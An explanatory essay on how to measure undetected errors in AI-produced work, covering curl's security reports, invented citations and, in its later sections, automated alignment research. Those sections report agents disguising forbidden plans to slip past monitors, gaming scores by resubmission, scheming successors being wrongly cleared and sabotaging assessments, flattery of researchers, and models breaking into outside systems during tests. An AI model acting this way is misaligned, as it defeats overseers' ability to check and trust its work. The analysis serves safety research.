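To find out whether u has changed, researchers can give an old and a new author model the same tasks and send the papers through the same review. They then need three measurements for each model: the share of papers that pass review, the share of those papers in which a deep audit finds a serious error, and the audit's detection rate. The audit can use a random sample of the papers that passed, and the auditors shouldn't know which model wrote them. If the auditors confirm every error they report, then:

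u = share that pass × share found wrong / audit's detection rate

The table uses the rising case described earlier, in which u goes from 8% to 14%.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that pass review | 68% | 94% |
| Passed papers in which the audit finds an error | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Audit's detection rate | 70% | 50% |
| Undetected error rate, u | 8% | 14% |

The audit finds errors in a smaller share of the new model's papers, even though u has nearly doubled. Measuring the audit's detection rate only on the old model's papers would give a u of 10% for the new model instead of 14%. The estimates for both models omit any kind of error that the audit can never catch.

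These measurements show whether u changed but not why. To find out why, researchers also need the rate of caught errors, which they can get by confirming the errors that reviewers flagged. That rate and u together determine e and d.

The audit would take the most work. Even if the auditors caught every error, they would need about 350 passed papers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 8% to 14% at the usual 5% significance level. With the detection rates in the table, they would need nearly 700 from each. At three working days per audit, that would be about 4,200 days of work. AI auditors could do much of the searching, but people would still have to confirm the errors and measure how many the AI misses in each model's papers.

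## Testing the claim that slop is disappearing

An audit that takes thousands of working days is rarely practical, so most people judge AI research by the faults they notice. When they notice fewer, they may conclude that slop is disappearing. In full, the argument is:

- Reviewers find faults in a smaller share of the work than they used to.
- Reviewers still catch at least as large a share of the faults.
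- Therefore, a smaller share of the work contains faults.

The conclusion follows, but people seldom state the premise about detection, and counting caught faults cannot test it. The premise is nearly automatic for slop in the everyday sense, which readers recognize on sight, but the conclusion then covers only faults that people recognize.

The premise is also stricter than the conclusion requires, since papers can improve even if detection gets somewhat worse. Suppose reviewers used to catch 80% of errors and found one in 32% of papers, so the raw error rate was 40% and the undetected error rate was 8%. They now find an error in only 16% of papers. What this means depends on the current detection rate:

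| Detection rate now, d | Raw error rate now, e | Undetected error rate now, u |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 67% | 24% | 8% |
| 50% | 32% | 16% |
| 40% | 40% | 24% |

The papers contain fewer errors than before if review now catches more than 40% of them, but fewer errors get through only if it catches more than about 67%. If it catches 50%, the papers have improved, but twice as many errors get through as before. Claiming that fewer errors get through therefore requires better evidence about detection than claiming only that the papers have improved. Anyone making a claim about the number of undetected errors also has to account for any growth in the number of papers.

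### Security reports that maintainers can check

The claim is well supported for curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. People outside the project send its maintainers reports of suspected vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. The maintainers review these reports much as referees review papers, and a report is wrong if the vulnerability isn't real.

curl used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for a real vulnerability. The programmer Simon Willison quotes curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, as writing in May 2025 that the project had not yet received one valid report made with AI help. About one report in six had once described a real vulnerability, but by early 2026 it was one in 20 or 30, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*. The project ended the payments on February 1.

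Within three months, Stenberg wrote in the April blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, although reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and nearly all involved AI. The maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024. In the autumn post "ignore the slop", Stenberg wrote that slop reports had been "practically gone" since spring.

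Maintainers can judge these reports well because they can compare them with the code. Brockmeier recounts a credible-looking report from May 2025 about an attack using HTTP/3, a web protocol. The report blamed a function that did not exist in curl and included fake output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. Stenberg spent far too much time on it, but anyone with the source code could have searched for the function's name.

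Maintainers can also run the program to see whether the reported problem occurs. AI-written reports now often make this easier by including a reproducer, a short script that triggers the problem. Since October 26, 2026, curl has handled less serious vulnerabilities in public, so outsiders can challenge the maintainers' judgments too. The maintainers are badly overworked, which could make them less careful, but an invented vulnerability would still be hard to reproduce. They therefore probably still catch nearly all invented reports, and such reports really do seem to have become rare.

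The confirmation rate alone would be weaker evidence, because only 15% to 16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability. Many of the others still described something worth fixing. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of April 11, 2026 describes a week in which the maintainers received seven reports and confirmed one, and notes that reports often turned out to concern ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. On average, about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received in 2026 described "just a bug". Including the confirmed vulnerabilities, nearly six in ten reports described a real flaw.

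A batch of reports in November shows how misleading the confirmation rate can be. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes what happened after curl joined a free service in which Anthropic scans important open-source code with AI. The service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, and the maintainers sorted them as follows:

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
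| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the reports, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities, fewer than in April. The scanner usually overstated how serious the problem was. The maintainers had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which would have lowered the confirmation rate even if the reports had stayed the same.

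The completely wrong finding had the issue backwards, and applying its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

It is unclear why slop declined at curl. The project stopped paying for reports in February and moved back to its old reporting platform in March, while AI tools were also improving. Stenberg had suspected that people were sending slop for the money, so ending the payments could have reduced it. But according to Brockmeier, early data in February suggested that this might not make much difference. In an informal poll, developers from other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were also seeing more and better reports, which suggests that better tools were at least part of the reason.

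The maintainers' work hasn't decreased, even though there is less slop. Suppose they used to receive 100 reports over some period and confirmed 4% of them, leaving 96 that were not vulnerabilities. If they now receive 200 over the same period and confirm 15.5%, 169 are not vulnerabilities. Few of these are invented, but someone still has to read and assess each one.

### When polished writing stops being a useful sign

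Stenberg used to recognize AI-written reports partly by their style. They were too polite and too long, and they had perfect English and bullet points everywhere. These signs no longer help because AI is involved in every recent report, including the good ones. The maintainers can still check a report against the code, but an editor with many manuscripts may have little besides style on which to base a first impression.

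Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that good writing had become a less reliable sign of good research. They studied 2.1 million preprints posted to three repositories between January 2018 and June 2024, and used software to estimate which abstracts an AI had helped to write. They also scored the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and recorded whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

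More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI writing, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and in an analysis that measured promotional language instead of complexity.

*How the Rise of 'AI Slop' Is Changing Academic Research Writing* (The Conversation, 2025) summed up the study as "the slop is winning". This overstates the evidence, because publication is only a rough measure of quality and the study did not count errors. The AI-assisted papers with the most complex writing did worse in review, which suggests that polished prose did not fool the reviewers. Reviewers may have recognized weak research despite the prose, or they may have marked papers down for sounding like AI, but the study's data don't show which.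 The data also end before models that reason at length were available, so the pattern may have changed since.

The result matters most to people who use writing quality to decide what to read. Suppose 40 of 100 papers contain a serious error, and a busy editor rejects every badly written paper. If 60% of the flawed papers and 20% of the sound ones are badly written, the editor rejects 36 papers, 24 of them flawed. Then authors start polishing their drafts with AI, which leaves the research unchanged but cuts the share of badly written papers to 10% in each group. The submissions seem much better to the editor, who now rejects only 10 papers, 4 of them flawed, and sends 36 flawed papers on to reviewers instead of 16.

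Kusumegi and colleagues also estimated that researchers posted 36% to 60% more papers after they began using AI, depending on the repository. That estimate is in doubt because the study assumed each researcher adopted AI in the first month that the software flagged one of their abstracts. A researcher is more likely to have an abstract flagged in a month with five papers than in a month with one, so the method tends to place adoption in unusually productive months. The months just before adoption, by definition, had no flagged abstracts, so they tend to be unproductive.

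Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed how strong this effect can be. They replaced the AI detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing an ordinary word such as "data", "paper" or "find", and the apparent rise in output was about as large as with the real detector. AI may still help researchers write more papers, but this method can't show it. The criticism doesn't affect the finding about polished writing, which doesn't depend on when an author adopted AI.

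### Invented citations

References to works that don't exist are among the best-known signs of careless AI use. Software can find possible cases by checking each reference against databases of published work. A person still has to check the results, since a missing record may only mean that the reference has a typo or the database is incomplete. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) searched computing education research and started with 464 suspicious references. Careful manual checks confirmed that 30 were invented.

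Models can learn not to invent references, because they can look up each reference before including it and developers can reward them for references that exist. However, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models still invented references when they could search the web, and therefore added a separate automatic check.

In November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that invented references "may be a thing of the past". Counts from published papers had been moving in the opposite direction. The largest come from an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers that Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose as follows:

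| Papers published in | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Other fields show similar increases. *Testing Our Foundations* found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports that the share of articles by scientists in the Netherlands that contain invented references has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT was released.

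These figures don't rule out a recent improvement, because published papers reflect the models that authors used months earlier. Topaz said in an interview with Lin (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), that biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. A paper published in January or February 2026 would therefore typically date from the second half of 2025, so the audit could not have shown whether the newest models had stopped inventing references.

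If later audits with the same software find fewer invented references, that would be good evidence that published papers contain fewer of them, since software can detect them about as well in new papers as in old ones. It would not show that models had stopped inventing references, because authors or journals might be removing them before publication. The *Science* family of journals already checks references automatically and had not found an invented one in any paper it had published, according to a STAT report cited by Li and Mei (2026) in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?").

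A decline also wouldn't show that authors describe their sources correctly. A reference can lead to a real paper whose findings are quite different from those attributed to it. Software that only looks up titles can't detect this, and most of the AI reviewers tested on astrophysics papers missed most false claims about cited work.

Invented references are also weak evidence about whether a paper's conclusions are true. Li and Mei describe a commentary that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. It had more than ten references, and most could not be found. Its authors said they had given Microsoft Copilot the database numbers of their sources, asked it to format the references, and failed to check the result. If that is right, the mistake arose in formatting and the argument could have been sound, so an invented reference is not always a serious error.

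Still, readers lose a warning sign when invented references disappear. An author who didn't check the references may not have checked the calculations either, so an editor who finds an invented reference has a reason to look harder at the rest. If software removes the invented references and nobody checks the calculations, the paper looks more carefully checked than it is.

### How undetected errors could fall

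There are good reasons to expect undetected errors to become rarer. Author models may make far fewer mistakes of every kind, AI reviewers are getting better, and software can check some claims almost perfectly. Better reviewers and software can also reduce the errors in submitted papers, because an author model can use them before it submits.

Suppose that 20 of 100 papers contain an error that software could find, such as a miscalculation, and another 20 contain an error that takes judgment to find, such as a badly chosen control. Human reviewers catch 80% of the first kind and 30% of the second, so 18 errors get through. Then a better author model halves both kinds, software catches 99% of the errors it can check, and AI reviewers raise detection of the others to 45%:

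| | Errors before | Missed before | Errors after | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors software can find | 20 | 4 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Errors that take judgment | 20 | 14 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Total | 40 | 18 | 20 | 5.6 |

The undetected error rate falls by more than two-thirds. It would still fall if the remaining errors of judgment were all too subtle for reviewers to catch, because only 10.1 errors would then go undetected.

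The result depends mainly on whether author models make fewer errors of judgment. If the number of judgment errors stayed at 20 and reviewers caught only 5% of them, 19.1 errors would get through in total, slightly more than before, even with nearly perfect software. Optimists therefore have a stronger case in fields where machines can easily check for most of the important mistakes. They would also have a strong case if models improved as much on work that is hard to check as on work that is easy to check.

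Better checkers can also find errors that earlier reviewers missed. Brockmeier reports that AI tools helped Stenberg find more than 100 bugs in curl that other methods, including ordinary code analyzers and security audits, had missed. Topaz's team found thousands of invented references in papers that had already passed peer review. But finding an error doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects it. At the time of the team's audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

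### Mistakes in the opposite direction

Undetected errors can increase while caught errors decrease, but that doesn't mean they have. The earlier example of such an increase used invented numbers to show that it is possible. Evidence that a model's wrong answers to mathematics problems are harder to catch makes an increase more plausible, but it doesn't measure the undetected error rate in research papers.

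Anyone who thinks undetected errors are rising should be able to say how far detection must have fallen. Suppose caught errors drop from 32% of papers to 2%, and undetected errors started at 8%. Undetected errors have risen only if reviewers now catch fewer than 20% of errors. If a realistic test with planted errors found that reviewers still caught 60%, undetected errors would have fallen to about 1.3% of papers. Without such a test, the small number of caught errors is weak evidence for either side.

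Treating every result as bad news is also a mistake. If we take a fall in caught errors as a sign that the errors have become subtler, and a rise as a sign that the work has become worse, then no count of caught errors could be evidence of improvement.

A rise in caught errors may only mean that people are looking harder. *curl 8.23.0* fixed 24 vulnerabilities after a 42-day development cycle, according to its release notes. That is a tenth of the 239 the project had fixed in its history. By November, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, though in April Stenberg had expected closer to 50 for the whole year.

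In curl's case, the code is the work under review and the security reports are the reviews. The reports had become both more numerous and more accurate, which can raise these totals even if the code is no worse. With the figures used earlier, doubling the reports and raising the confirmation rate from 4% to 15.5% would increase confirmed vulnerabilities from 4 to 31. The developers also add some new flaws as they change the program, as Stenberg acknowledges, so the totals can't show that the code has improved. But each old flaw they fix had previously gone undetected.

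Part of any increase in the total number of invented citations could come from growth in the number of papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates such a total, 146,932 in 2025 across four large collections of papers. The number of affected papers at a conference also depends on how many papers it accepts. The *Lancet* audit avoids this problem by reporting the share of papers affected. That share rose about tenfold, and a switch to better software can't explain the rise because the audit used one checking system for all the years it covered.

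## Undetected errors in automated alignment research

Developers can fix a hidden flaw in curl once someone finds it. An undetected error in AI safety research may be harder to undo, because people might discover it only after deploying a dangerous system they believed was safe. The risk is greatest in alignment research, where researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to check that they do. AI companies already use AI for much of this work and plan to hand over more.

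### Why labs want AI to do alignment research

The main reason to automate alignment research is speed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that leading models now help to build their successors, and asks whether they can give alignment research the same boost. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) warns that if AI labor speeds up the work of making AI more capable, while safety still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, the people will probably run out of time.

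Carlsmith proposes as a milestone an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such an AI should be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), and it could then help with that harder problem. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) sets a similar goal for Anthropic. By January 2026, Anthropic's Claude was writing almost all of the alignment team's research code. In an informal poll, the team's managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

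Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe how such a program might proceed. Researchers first confirm that one AI agent is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. People and copies of that agent then study the next, more capable agent and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If this safety assessment is reassuring enough, the developers deploy the new agent, which helps assess the one after it.

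Small risks add up over such a chain. If each assessment had an independent 3% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A wrongly cleared agent could then sabotage later assessments.

### Why the errors might go unnoticed

Bowkis and colleagues argue that an assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is sabotaging the research. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have a clear standard of success (such as whether a proof is valid), from fuzzy tasks, which have no such standard and whose results experts may disagree about. Their argument concerns fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, rather than those people can judge easily, such as whether a photo contains a bus.

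Science has often involved such tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travel through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

A safety assessment requires at least two hard judgments. The first is how much the test results reveal about the AI. Researchers can't give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. The second is how to combine results from many papers when the same mistake could affect several of them.

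Work that looks crisp also involves fuzzy judgments. An agent that searches for a model's weaknesses has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to set up each test and how to interpret what the model does.

People make errors on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot:

- Training for human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the others.
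- Agents may make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.
- Agents share training data and often the same underlying model, so their work is more likely to contain related errors.
- Agents can produce so much research that nobody can trace all the connections between the results.
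- Some solutions may depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

The evidence for these reasons varies. Wen and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the first, despite the problems with its code, and studies of AI judges show that models often share errors. But nobody has measured how often agents make mistakes too strange for people to notice. A revealing file name is easy to catch once reviewers know to look for it. The concern about arguments that people can't follow applies mostly to future systems.

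The last premise is that researchers cannot safely learn from failure. Later experiments expose many mistakes in most fields, but in alignment they could come too late, so agents would have to judge correctly the first time. Training agents on human approval cannot ensure this if human judgment is flawed.

Developers could instead train agents on tasks that are easier to judge and hope that the skill carries over, but they would struggle to confirm that it had. They could also try to break a hard task into parts that people can judge, but some parts would still require difficult judgments, and no existing method is good at combining uncertain answers that depend on one another.

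Bowkis and colleagues conclude only that AI research could contain more errors after review than comparable human research. They do not measure an error rate, and they acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch.

Their five reasons mostly suggest a lower detection rate, d, for AI research and are little evidence about its raw error rate, e. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors in human research but only 30% of those in AI research, AI research would still have fewer undetected errors as long as its raw error rate was below about 57% of the human rate.

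### Claims that are unsafe to test by trying

Griffin compares alignment with drug development in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Giving people an untested drug shows directly whether it works but might kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the result may not hold for people.

Developers who want more capable AI have options between these extremes. To train an AI to make money, they could have it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and finally run a company. The risk rises gradually, and they learn something at each stage. Even when a research idea is hard to judge in advance, its effect eventually shows up in benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that getting feedback on more capable AI is fairly safe, not that building it is.

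Directly testing an alignment method for superintelligence would mean deploying the superintelligence and seeing whether it causes a catastrophe. Asking people whether the research looks good is safer but may reward the wrong work. Griffin therefore worries that alignment research could fall behind even if the alignment problem is solvable.

How serious this is depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, developers may discover mistakes while they are still survivable. This happened in 2026, when Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In a September assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behavior, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. With a much more capable system,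 developers might not have time to add tests after a failure.

### How correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion

A safety assessment can be wrong even if each paper it relies on is right. Bowkis and colleagues therefore distinguish errors within a paper from errors in combining papers. In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI's behavior by the character that training brought out in it. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading in the same way.

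They give no probabilities, but a simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that:

- the successor has a 50% chance of scheming before anyone tests it;
- each paper reports one test, which a successor that isn't scheming always passes;
- if the theory is right, a scheming successor has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others;
- if the theory is wrong, a scheming successor passes every test; and
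- the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not the successor is scheming.

The successor passes all ten tests. An assessor who treats the tests as independent calculates that a scheming successor would pass them all only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of the time, and puts the risk of scheming at about 0.1%. The correct probability that a scheming successor passes all ten is 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 10.1%. A successor that isn't scheming would pass every time, so the risk is 0.101/(1 + 0.101), or 9.2%, which is more than 90 times the assessor's estimate.

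| Tests passed | Risk if the tests were independent | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

More papers that share the assumption cannot reduce the risk below 9.1%. But if the successor passed one test that doesn't depend on the theory, and that a scheming successor would pass half the time, the risk would fall from 9.2% to 4.8%.

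Reviewers who read the ten papers one at a time might find nothing wrong, because each paper could report its results accurately and state its assumption openly. The undetected error rate, u, for the papers would then be zero, even though the assessment based on them was badly wrong. Someone has to review the assessment itself and check what its evidence has in common.

It can be difficult to see how papers are connected. They may share a research method, a reviewer's bias or an assumption that nobody has noticed. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, all the conclusions that relied on this being impossible might fail at once. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make the connections easier to see, but people would have to trust whoever chose the papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from forecasting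 and from safety engineering, where engineers map how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

People might also protect themselves by giving less weight to research they know an AI produced. The main harm from hidden errors would then be that people learned very little from a huge amount of research, not that they became overconfident. But giving all AI research less weight doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. If the assessor counted each of the ten tests as half a test, the estimated risk would be 3.0%, still only a third of the true figure. With twenty tests counted the same way, it would be back to 0.1%.

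### Whether slop is more dangerous than scheming

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that slop is a likelier route to disaster than scheming. In Wentworth's scenario, a lab asks a roughly human-level AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces an answer that looks fine at first glance, and the lab can't test it without building the superintelligence. The lab wrongly concludes that it has solved the problem and goes ahead.

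Errors in automated alignment research could go undetected in several ways. The AI might flatter researchers by defending their favorite ideas. When asked to find faults in its own proposal, it might give reassuring arguments with subtle gaps. Researchers might also correctly confirm that the AI isn't scheming and still miss its errors, because an honest AI can be wrong about how to align a superintelligence.

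Wentworth criticizes research on "AI control", which aims to prevent disaster even if AI systems try to cause one. He thinks 2% to 20% is a sensible estimate of the chance that early, roughly human-level AI schemes successfully, but he thinks most of the total risk lies elsewhere. Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control research, replied that Wentworth had identified real limitations, but that they did not justify giving control less than about 20% of the effort in AI safety. About eight months later, Wentworth noted that they had still not debated their main disagreement, over how likely early scheming is and how hard it would be to fix.

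Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objects that an AI that produces slop is nearly the same thing as an AI that doesn't work very well. In his view, if its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for making AI more capable should fail too, so it is unclear how such an AI would help anyone build a superintelligence.

An AI that makes errors equally often in capabilities and alignment research may help only with capabilities, partly because developers can quickly test capability ideas and discard the ones that don't work. Suppose an AI produces 100 ideas in each field, and 90 of each are wrong. If testing exposes 88 of the wrong capability ideas, developers keep 12 ideas, 10 of which work. If reviewers catch only 45 of the wrong alignment ideas, developers keep 55, and 45 of those are wrong.

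Byrnes agrees that trial and error makes capabilities easier to improve than alignment. But Byrnes thinks it matters little whether AI fails at alignment by producing convincing slop or by admitting that it doesn't know, because people will build superintelligence anyway. The difference matters a great deal if labs would wait after an admission of failure, because then only the slop would lead them to go ahead.

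Fixing the faults that people notice might not be enough. In a comment on Greenblatt's essay about misaligned models, Dai distinguishes AI that mainly tries to look successful from AI that tries hard but makes innocent mistakes. People can see the first problem on easy tasks, so developers are likely to fix it. Dai suggests that innocent mistakes may be more dangerous because they are harder to see, and the resulting solutions could look good even to the AI itself.

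### How much of the work people can check

Carlsmith expects that people will be able to check much of alignment research about as well as they check ordinary science. Some of it has a clear numerical goal, such as reducing how often a model cheats. Much of the rest is experimental. People have to interpret the results, but they can test the predictions of their interpretations with further experiments.

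Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, where people can only think and argue because no experiment or formal proof can settle the question. Examples include identifying new threats and planning an overall safety strategy. People have a weaker record in such fields, and philosophers and political thinkers often disagree for a very long time. Carlsmith considers safety assessments partly conceptual too, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgment about risk. Bowkis and colleagues largely agree on this point.

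They differ more about what to expect. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experimental work will be most of what people need to build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers. Large numbers of AI agents could also test ways of checking research, which might make conceptual work easier to evaluate. That depends on whether checking methods that work when researchers know the answer also work when they don't.

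Checking an AI's work may still be harder than checking a colleague's. Carlsmith points out that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI, so they have to rely more on the work itself.

Leike is more optimistic, because the first AI that can do alignment research at a human level will be working in its overseers' own field, so they should be able to read and understand its work. Many parts of the field also have measures of progress. Anthropic runs automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke misbehavior and another judges the result, and these showed its models improving considerably during 2025. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

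Leike also acknowledges that Anthropic has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. As a workaround, developers could train models on examples of good research judgment, or have them replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would remove many results due to chance, but agents that share a wrong assumption could keep reproducing the same mistake.

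A commenter on Leike's essay makes a broader version of this objection. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that protection would weaken if one model did most of a field's research. The model would also make too many small judgments for anyone to check each one. Leike thinks most of these judgments don't matter much, and replied that people will still evaluate the important results for some time and can instruct the models to avoid errors they share. But such instructions can only cover shared errors that people have noticed.

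The measures of progress have limits too. One of Leike's examples is "performance gap recovered", which researchers use to study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Calculating this fraction requires the correct answers, which researchers won't have for the problems where they need supervision most.

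Leike cites Claude Opus 4.5 as evidence of progress, but in an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt found that both that model and Opus 4.6 behaved considerably worse in use than Anthropic's published assessments suggest. Greenblatt attributes this partly to using the models for unusually difficult tasks, and partly to Anthropic relying too much on its own measures and staff's experience.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

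In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI on a part of alignment research where success is measurable. They chose ten common failures, including deception, complying with harmful requests, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time.

Each agent studied earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agent kept trying for up to 48 hours. The score was how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one the method closed. Improving from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. The share closed by the best methods ranged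 from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. But the human figure is an average of six single attempts, while the score for each AI run is the best of many attempts. The people also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

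They used several checks to find out whether the improvements were real:

| Check | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark hidden from the agents | Methods that work only on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve | Failures that no benchmark measures |
| Audits using newly invented conversations | Misbehavior in unfamiliar situations | Misbehavior that the auditing model fails to provoke or recognize |
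| Tests on models up to 4.7 times larger | Methods that work only on one small model | Failures that return after extensive further training |
| Tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions | Large losses of ability | Smaller losses, and losses of other abilities |
| AI monitors reading the agents' code and transcripts | Rule-breaking that is visible in either | Cheating that an agent hides well |

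On the hidden benchmark, the leading method improved on the original model for all ten failures. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so these checks could expose methods that merely raised a score. The audits also showed improvement in nearly every case, but the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both conducted and judged them. If it failed to recognize some kind of misbehavior in one role, it was unlikely to catch it in the other.

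The ability tests show how a check can miss a problem. Anthropic's summary states that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. According to the study's appendix, the best method for each of the ten failures lowered the model's instruction-following score, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods passed because each drop was within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues explain that the tests could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

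One such drop could easily be due to chance, but ten out of ten are less likely to be. If each score were independently and equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The true chance is higher because the tests used the same questions and some used the same starting model. Still, the combined results show a clear pattern that is easy to miss when looking at them one at a time.

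The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The true rate would be about 3% if the monitors caught 80% of the cheating and about 12% if they caught 20%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, though future models might not.

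In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the audit score itself, so that score is weaker evidence than a test it had not been working toward.

Chen and colleagues chose problems where a benchmark decides whether a method works, and they warn that their results may not extend to the fuzzy tasks that concern Bowkis and colleagues. The study is good evidence that AI can do useful alignment research when good tests exist. People still had to read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to judge whether it was a good test.

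### How researchers could measure the risk

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on fuzzy tasks where researchers know the right answer. Agents could continue real research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, and researchers could compare the agents' conclusions with the actual results. Researchers could also use work that experts can judge but beginners can't. The beginners would act as the human overseers, and the experts would count the errors the beginners missed.

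Researchers could also have one agent hide errors in a collection of papers, then ask people with AI assistants to find them. This would give a detection rate for alignment research, with the usual limits of planted errors. To test whether agents can combine evidence, researchers could ask them to predict groups of related events. An agent that treated the events as independent would be too confident about how many would turn out the same way.
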